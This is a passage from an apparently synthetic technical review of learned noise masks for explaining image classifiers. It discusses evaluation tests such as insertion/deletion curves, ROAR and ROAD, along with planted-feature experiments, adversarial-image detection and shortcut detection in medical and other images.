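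The insertion curve measures how soon the kept part becomes sufficient, and the deletion curve measures how soon the removed part proves necessary. A LAN mask is meant to mark a sufficient part, so insertion is the fairer test for it. On the two-pixel detector that fires if either pixel is on, the output drops only once both pixels are removed, so the deletion score is 0.75 for every possible mask. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from ordering the same image's pixels at random.

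*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on the deletion curve and spread-out maps do better on the insertion curve. It treats deletion as the better measure because that curve starts at the real image.

The replacement matters as much here as in training. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may call an oval region on a plain canvas a balloon. They use blur for insertion to avoid sharp edges, and a constant for deletion because a good classifier can guess what a small blurred patch contained.

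### Testing with the training noise

A mask trained with one kind of noise has an advantage when the test uses the same kind. For example, a photograph of a black cat on a white sofa can be reduced to two brightness values, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The classifier's score for "cat" is sofa × (1 − cat), which is high when the cat is dark and the sofa is light. If the mask is trained with black as the replacement, replacing the cat doesn't change the score, so the mask ranks the sofa first. If it is trained with white, replacing the sofa doesn't change the score, so the mask ranks the cat first.

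| Mask trained with | Insertion score on a black canvas | Insertion score on a white canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each mask scores better than the other when tested with the noise it was trained on, although the classifier uses the region each mask keeps. This advantage follows from the training objective. If a mask keeps 20% of an image and the output hardly changes, the insertion curve for the same noise is already high at 20%.

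Some published comparisons test a method with the same perturbation it uses to make its masks, which can favor that method. RISE estimates importance by dimming pixels to black, and its deletion test also sets pixels to black. On ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score, where lower is better, of 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which never uses black pixels. RISE's lead on insertion, 0.727 to 0.677, is more convincing because that test uses a blurred image as its canvas. Formby and colleagues use the same noise to train SANM and to compute both curves, so its narrow lead over occlusion is weak evidence. Their choice of noise was still sensible, since their classifier had seen it in training.

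The remedy is to learn the mask again with a second kind of noise and to draw both curves with a kind that none of the compared methods used.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy through lost evidence or missingness bias. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which retrains the network after removing the pixels.

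1. Compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important 10% of each image with the average colour, and repeat this for 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on intact images. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar to the original network. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, did much better.

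The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network as well. The result is harder to interpret if accuracy doesn't drop. For example, a correct mask for the tank detector marks the clouds. If the clouds are removed, a new network could learn to recognise the tanks and stay accurate, so the correct mask would get a bad score.

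Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this problem. They generated data with 16 features that share a strong random disturbance, and only four of them also carry a weak signal about the label. They removed the other twelve first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. But a linear model fitted to such data normally uses all 16 features, because the other twelve help it subtract the disturbance.

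A three-feature version makes this easier to see. Let $z$ and $\eta$ be independent standard normal random variables, and let the label indicate whether $z$ is positive.

$$x_1=\tfrac{z}{10}+\eta,\qquad x_2=-\tfrac{z}{10}+\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta$$

Suppose the trained network computes $x_1-x_3$, which equals $z/10$, so it is always right. Setting $x_3$ to 0 changes the output to $z/10+\eta$ and lowers its accuracy to 53%. A new network trained without $x_3$ can learn $x_1-x_2$ and always be right, so ROAR would count $x_3$ as unimportant. That is correct for the data, but the first network depends on $x_3$, and a noise mask is supposed to explain that network.

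ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods and used the small CIFAR-10 images for that reason. Per-input masks add more computation because the test needs a mask for every training image. Stalder and colleagues measured roughly 100 seconds per image for extremal perturbations, so masks for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about four years on one graphics card.

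Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) avoid the retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a linear mixture of its neighbours plus some noise. A second network, trained to detect the filled pixels, did so much less accurately than when they were filled with a constant colour, so the shape of the removed region reveals less about the class. On CIFAR-10, with eight explanation methods, the results with and without retraining agreed well enough that they dropped the retraining. ROAD therefore tests the original network, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

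### Learned masks and the bias towards blur

Learned masks do well in ROAR. Zhang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 in 2021. When integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP chose the pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. But extremal perturbations, InputIBA, the hidden-layer bottleneck and Grad-CAM all found pixels that mattered. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM were slightly ahead, and Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because their maps are smooth. After smoothing, InputIBA's maps did about as well as those two.

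Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show how strong this effect can be in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. In the 2026 version, they removed either scattered pixels or one randomly placed rectangle from bird photographs, without using any explanation method. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, where lower counts as better.

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
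| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet blurring the maps of existing methods improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small.

A two-pixel example from the same paper shows how a score can improve while the map gets worse. The label equals the left pixel. One network uses the left pixel and another uses the right. A good map marks whichever pixel the network uses. A processing step that always marks the left pixel gets a better ROAR score on average, even though it produces the same map for both networks.

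Song and colleagues tested gradient-based methods but not learned masks. The bias toward smooth maps probably helps learned masks, since many of them use a coarse grid or a smoothness term. It also affects recent work, such as Hong and colleagues' 2025 bottleneck method for vision transformers, which Song and colleagues list among the papers that rely on ROAR. Newer proposals include F-Fidelity (2025), another test of faithfulness, and a 2025 framework for estimating how inconsistent such measures are. None of these results establishes how learned masks would rank against gradient methods of equal smoothness. Testing that would require blurring all the maps to the same degree and adding random rectangles as a baseline. Song and colleagues recommend at least reporting each map's smoothness next to its score.

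### Planting a feature

In a planted-feature test, the experimenter builds the data so that the network will rely on a particular feature, then checks whether the mask finds it. Grimm and colleagues ran this test on a tank detector, with clouds as the planted feature. They also confirmed that the detector misses tanks without clouds. This confirmation is essential because the experimenter controls the data but not what the network learns from them. A fuller version would test the detector on pictures with only a cloud, only a tank, both and neither, and examine the mask only if the detector's answers depend on the cloud rather than the tank.

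The test also needs a control. Clouds are large and bright, so a method that marks large bright shapes would pass without using the network. The control is a second network, trained on pictures in which clouds are equally common with and without tanks. Its mask should keep the tank and let noise replace the clouds. Grimm and colleagues don't report such a control.

On images of small digits in random positions, the researchers' masks show a faint grid across the background, which they interpret as the places where the classifier looks for a digit. They predicted lower accuracy where the grid is absent, moved even smaller digits across the image, and found that accuracy fell near the edges. They then deliberately created a blind spot by training a new classifier and mask network on images that never have a digit in the bottom right corner. The grid disappeared from that corner, and accuracy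 fell there too.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. That corner is black in every training image, so bootstrapped noise replaces black pixels with black pixels, and the mask rises to 1 there whatever the classifier does. Accuracy falls because the classifier wasn't trained on digits in that position. Since both results follow from the data, the grid would probably disappear from the corner even if the classifier had random weights. Grimm and colleagues didn't randomise the weights, draw insertion or deletion curves, or retrain on altered images. They present example masks, these accuracy maps and the tank test, but don't compare their method with any other explanation method.

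Even a well-controlled test with a planted feature is easier than real use, because the feature is usually large and simple and the experimenter knows where to look for it. Someone with a faulty classifier has to recognise the fault from the mask alone.

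## Using masks to find out why a network fails

A mask that has passed its checks is still only a picture. Turning it into a diagnosis takes four more steps:

1. Make masks for many inputs, including some that the network gets wrong.
2. State in words what the network seems to rely on, such as "it recognises tanks by the clouds above them".
3. Predict an input on which the network should fail if the statement is true, and a closely matched input on which it should succeed.
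4. Run the network on both.

The test is necessary because a noise mask marks a part of the input that is sufficient for the network's answer, and the network may be able to reach the same answer in another way. The prediction must also be one that could easily turn out false if the stated reason is wrong. Suppose the stated reason has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is right, the network has a 95% chance of failing on the test input. If the network would still have a 90% chance of failing when the reason is wrong, seeing it fail raises the chance that the reason is right from 50% to only 51%. If it would have a 10% chance of failing when the reason is wrong, seeing it fail raises that chance to 90%.

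### The tank detector

Grimm and colleagues deliberately trained a tank detector that would fail. A program generated pictures by placing trees, clouds and tanks at random, but included clouds only in pictures with a tank. A simple convolutional network trained on these pictures was highly accurate on test pictures made the same way, but it missed tanks under a clear sky. The mask kept the cloud and marked the tank as unimportant.

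Explaining the failure would take both the mask and the missed tanks. If every tank picture has a cloud, a detector could follow any of three rules without making an error in training.

| The detector fires for | Sufficient part of a picture with both | Tank, clear sky | Cloud, no tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cloud | cloud | silent | fires |
| a cloud or a tank | either one | fires | fires |
| a cloud and a tank together | both | silent | silent |

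The mask kept only the cloud, so the detector doesn't need both a cloud and a tank. The detector missed tanks under a clear sky, so a tank alone isn't enough. The diagnosis is right because only the rule in the top row fits both results.

However, Grimm and colleagues planted the fault, so they were demonstrating the method rather than discovering an unknown fault. They also give no accuracy figures for tanks with and without clouds.

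The example comes from an old story in which the US military trained a network to find camouflaged tanks and later discovered that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Grimm and colleagues call the story "(allegedly) apocryphal", and it probably is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, traces printed versions back to a 1992 text by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The versions differ on whose tanks they were, who took the photographs and whether the network had detected clouds, shadows, brightness or a difference in how the film was developed.

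The essay's best candidate for the story's origin is a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. He commented that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The research may have been a system by Kanal and Randall, whose 1964 paper mentions no such failure. Kanal later wrote that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

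If the network in the story had learned to rely on overall brightness, a noise mask would have been little help. Overall brightness is an average that weights every pixel equally, and in the earlier linear example, pixels with equal weights get equal mask values. The mask would be a uniform grey, so nothing in it would suggest the weather. Reliance on clouds would be much easier to detect because clouds occupy particular parts of the picture.

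Another well-known example, a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, was also deliberately faulty. As the essay points out, the inventors of LIME trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

### "Detect, then classify"

Grimm and colleagues come closer to the full procedure with Translated MNIST. Their masks show a background grid that hardly changes from image to image and a blob of importance around each digit. They interpret this to mean that the classifier first detects a digit somewhere, then directs attention to that region to identify it. If so, the classifier should do worse where the grid is missing, and their map of accuracy on digits shrunk from 12 by 12 pixels to 7 by 7 does show more errors towards the edges.

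This prediction was a safe one for anyone who knew how the images were made. If a 12-by-12 digit is equally likely to land anywhere in a 28-by-28 image, it has 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions. The digit's square covers a pixel in the middle in 144 of them and a corner pixel in just one. The classifier was therefore trained on very few strokes near the edges, so more errors were to be expected there. The same imbalance explains why the grid fades near the edges. Pixels there are nearly always black in both the image and the noise, so the mask can replace them with almost no change to the image.

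A better test would use only small digits away from the edges. It would compare those whose strokes cover the grid's important pixels with those whose strokes fall between them, at the same distance from the border. The accuracy map already has a value for every possible centre, so Grimm and colleagues could have made this comparison without running the classifier again.

The grid itself has at least three other explanations:

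- *A few pixels are enough.* Four well-placed pixels touch every possible 12-by-12 square in the image, and sixteen touch every 7-by-7 square. Since a digit's strokes don't fill its square, a real detector needs more than that, but still far fewer than all 784. The objective rewards every pixel the mask gives up, so it favours a sparse sample even if the classifier uses the whole background evenly.
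- *The grid breaks up other digits.* Each image used as bootstrapped noise contains a digit of its own. Replacing the whole background would put a second digit into the picture. A grid of black pixels cuts through its strokes and makes it harder to recognise. The mask can't anticipate where the second digit will land, which would explain why the grid is the same in every image.
- *The grid comes from the classifier's step size.* Both convolutional layers move their filters two pixels at a time, and Schulz and colleagues found that skipped positions can produce a grid in a mask.

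Both explanations can be tested. If the grid breaks up other digits, it should change when the noise contains scattered dots instead of digits. If the grid comes from the filters' step size, it should change for a classifier whose filters move one pixel at a time.

The classifier's design also makes it unlikely that the network first detects the digit and then classifies it. The network has two convolutional layers and one final layer. A unit in the second convolutional layer receives information from a patch only 10 pixels wide, which is narrower than a digit. The final layer computes the score for each digit class as a weighted sum of these local features from all over the image. Finding the digit would require combining information from the whole image, which happens only in the final layer, so there is no later layer to process the right region. Some features may well respond to any stroke,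 but that is a much weaker claim than that the network detects the digit before classifying it.

### The empty corner

The experiment with no digits in the bottom right corner has the weakness described earlier. The noise there is as blank as the images, so the mask inevitably marks the corner as irrelevant for any classifier. The prediction of errors in that corner was correct, but the mask contributed nothing to it. An average of all the training images would reveal the same gap in the data.

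Taking the noise from the original dataset, where digits do appear in the corner, would make this a real test. If the mask still rose to 1 there, the classifier would indeed be ignoring the corner. But the classifier was never trained on strokes there, so its response to them probably depends a good deal on its random starting weights. A digit in the corner might therefore disturb the output, and the mask would then have to keep the corner blank. Both explanations, that the classifier ignores the corner and that it reacts arbitrarily to what is there, predict errors on digits in the corner. Only the first predicts that adding a second digit there would not harm recognition of a digit elsewhere.

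### Flagging adversarial images

An adversarial image contains small, deliberate changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017) used LAN masks to detect such images on CIFAR-10. They trained a mask network for an image classifier, then trained another network, the mask classifier, to predict an image's class from its mask alone. The system flags an image as adversarial if the two classifiers disagree.

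The experiments used three attacks. FGSM changes every pixel slightly, JSMA changes selected pixels one after another, and C&W looks for a change that is small overall. The table gives results for attacked images that fooled the classifier and an equal number of normal images.

| Attack | Mask keeps its class | Adversarial images flagged | Normal images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.3% | 87.8% | 61.4% |
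| JSMA | 87.8% | 96.0% | 61.4% |
| C&W | 99.7% | 86.0% | 61.4% |

The system flagged 84.3% to 91.7% of adversarial images made to fool a different network and accepted 64.7% to 75.0% of the normal images.

The system's main weakness is that it raises a false alarm for 38.6% of normal images, as the last column shows. If one image in a hundred were an adversarial image made with FGSM, only about one alarm in 45 would be correct. The false alarms happen because the mask classifier classifies only 60% of the masks correctly, while the image classifier classifies 82% of the images correctly.

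The mask classifier's errors also explain why C&W has the lowest detection rate in the table even though it leaves the masks almost unchanged. The system misses an adversarial image when the mask classifier predicts the same wrong class as the network. Since C&W hardly ever changes the mask's class, nearly all of its misses must be images whose masks the classifier already assigned to that wrong class before the attack.

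Nguyen and colleagues then removed the 40% of images whose masks the mask classifier had mislabeled. On the rest, the system flagged every adversarial image and accepted every normal one. The filter almost guarantees these perfect scores. For example, a picture of a ship passes the filter only if the mask classifier labels its mask "ship".

- The normal picture passes automatically if the image classifier also labels it "ship".
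- An attack changes the image classifier's answer to, say, "frog". If the mask still gives "ship", the two answers differ, and the system flags the picture automatically.

The filter guarantees every finding except that the masks of the remaining images kept their class under every attack. The filter also needs each image's correct label, and anyone who has the labels doesn't need a detector.

It is doubtful that the masks explain anything here. The mask network receives only the image, so it and the mask classifier together form a second image classifier, which is less accurate than the original. The attacks were aimed at the original and often failed to fool the second one. An ordinary second classifier might detect adversarial images just as well, and testing one would have shown whether masks add anything. Nguyen and colleagues also criticise other defences because attackers can adapt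 to them, but they report no attack aimed at both of their own classifiers.

If the classifier's answer switches from "ship" to "frog" but the mask stays the same, the mask doesn't explain the new answer. The same region may matter in both cases, since an attack can alter the pixels that show the ship, but the mask still doesn't show why the answer changed. It may also be invalid for the altered picture. A valid mask has to preserve the answer "frog" when noise replaces everything else, and the noise would probably destroy many of the small changes that "frog" depends on. A per-input mask optimised on the altered picture is better suited to explaining an adversarial error, because its training compares each output with the wrong answer.

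### Faults that the user doesn't suspect

In all these cases, the researchers either planted the fault or could deduce it from the data. It is harder to find a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use) without knowing what to look for. Two studies of this problem used gradients and other explanation methods, but not learned noise masks.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. It was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the explanation methods placed much of the importance on the background. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, all but two methods scored 0.44 to 0.70 against an ideal map that marks only the background,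 and the other two scored below 0.1. The paper also reports scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but these come from an easier comparison in which each method's own map of the empty background helps define the right answer.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each person saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. For a sound classifier, the median ratings were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For one that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the faulty classifier. They rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were visibly wrong, a sign that is missing when a classifier uses a shortcut that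 produces correct answers.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They called a classifier faulty if adding the same feature to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and sound if the figure was below 10%.

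The next table compares the maps for tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method would score high for the faulty classifier and low for the sound one.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty | Hand X-rays, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
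| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, maps from the classifier without the fault resemble the tag almost as much as maps from the faulty one do, and slightly more when the method uses gradients. A person who saw a highlighted tag would have good reason to suspect a fault but couldn't tell which classifier had it. For the blurred background, which has no distinct shape, the methods didn't reliably reveal the fault even when it was known.

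A study had 200 participants, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of the participants learned in advance which shortcuts a classifier might use. The table gives the median willingness to recommend each classifier.

| Explanation shown | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
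| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag". It was the only method with which participants rejected the faulty classifier, and only when they knew about the possible shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unknown shortcuts, which is fair if "works" means that people reject the classifier. But participants who hadn't been warned rated the faulty classifier a point lower with an explanation than without one, and with SmoothGrad they rated it a point below the sound one. The maps seem to have made them doubt the classifier without giving them enough reason to reject it.

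A noise mask might produce fewer false alarms. If a classifier correctly ignores the tag, noise can replace the tag without changing the output, and the mask should rise to 1 there. With bootstrapped noise, a mask might even reveal the shortcut in an image that has no tag. If a fifth of the noise images have a tag, and pasting it in cuts the probability of the original class from nearly 1 to 1%, then replacing the empty spot where tags appear adds about 0.2 × 4.6 = 0.92 nats to the loss. If the tag covers 2% of the image, the reward for replacing that spot at β = 5 is only 0.1 nats, so the mask has to mark an apparently empty spot as important, which should prompt the user to investigate. This doesn't work if the user has the classifier but no tagged images to use as noise, because the mask then marks the spot as irrelevant. These are predictions from the objective, and the two studies don't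 test them.

### Watermarks and edges

In one often-cited success, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark that a horse classifier turned out to rely on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark is good evidence of such a fault. They trained classifiers on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

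The table gives each classifier's score for telling cats from dogs (100 is perfect and 50 is chance).

| Watermark in training | Tested with mostly dogs marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Only the classifier in the top row learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, and its score fell sharply when the watermark stopped being reliable. But five explanation methods highlighted the watermark for all three classifiers. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while the training data explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector gave similar pictures.

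Some of this importance is real, because the classifier trained without watermarks loses up to five points when they appear. The classifier in the middle row is stronger evidence against the methods, since its score barely changes but its maps still highlight the watermark. Even this classifier may need to process the watermark in order to discount it, as Clark and colleagues point out. A highlighted feature can therefore be a shortcut, a disturbance or something the network has learned to correct for. Unlike the maps, the table of scores distinguishes these cases, which is the reason to test the network on new inputs. The study didn't include noise masks, so it is unknown whether they separate the three classifiers any better.

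### Medical images

Medical classifiers can learn many real shortcuts. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puvol-Antón and colleagues (2025) list scanner types, text markers, chest drains and surgical marks on the skin. They object that most audits of this kind inspect maps one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. A chest drain is visible, but the type of scanner may slightly change the whole image, like brightness in the tank story. Achara and colleagues instead propose a quantitative, automated audit based on the maps.

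*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also combines results from many images. It divides pictures into meaningful regions, such as "sky" or "road", and summarises the importance of each region over many maps. On a dataset derived from ImageNet, this revealed shortcuts that occur in only a small share of images and hardly affect accuracy. The same approach would suit noise masks, because looking at a few masks can miss a rare shortcut. If a tag appears in 2% of X-rays, a person who looks at 20 masks has a 67% chance of seeing no tag.

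Both methods help with the first two steps of the procedure. *RoentMod* (2025) is more useful for the last two, because it edits chest X-rays, which can then serve as the matched inputs that a prediction needs. The paper also notes that finding shortcuts with maps requires experts to review many of them by hand.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital. Before the analysis, they predicted that a classifier's map would be less concentrated on the chest when the classifier wrongly reported a finding than when it was right. They tested this on over 300,000 decisions per classifier, from the original hospital, another American one and two in Hanoi.

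The prediction that correct reports would have more concentrated maps than wrong ones mostly failed. At the original hospital, when a correct report was compared with a wrong one, the correct report had the more concentrated Grad-CAM map 48.4% of the time for the convolutional network and 52.4% for the transformer, where chance is 50%. The classifier's own confidence scored 64.6% and 66.0% on the same measure. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps carried some information, at 61.8%, but a rule fitted at the original hospital treated concentration as slight evidence that a report was wrong, so adding the maps made error detection worse. LIME and another explanation method, SHAP, showed a similar shift for this network.

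Confidence was also more useful than map concentration for filtering out wrong findings. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%.

Chapagai and colleagues convincingly explain that a confident false report needs strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct report. Their measure can reveal when a classifier relies on a tag in the corner of the X-ray, but not when it mistakes one shadow in the lung for another. The measure also reduces each map to a single coarse number, and the study had no human readers, who might have noticed more in the maps.

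The most serious failure in the study came from the threshold for reporting a finding, not from where the classifiers found their evidence. At the second American hospital, the convolutional network detected only about one of 121 X-rays with edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% of such X-rays at the original hospital. It still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it 83% of the time, but nearly all its scores had fallen below the threshold. Setting a new threshold with X-rays from the new hospital would fix this. A mask would not have revealed the problem, because it shows only which parts of an X-ray a score depends on.
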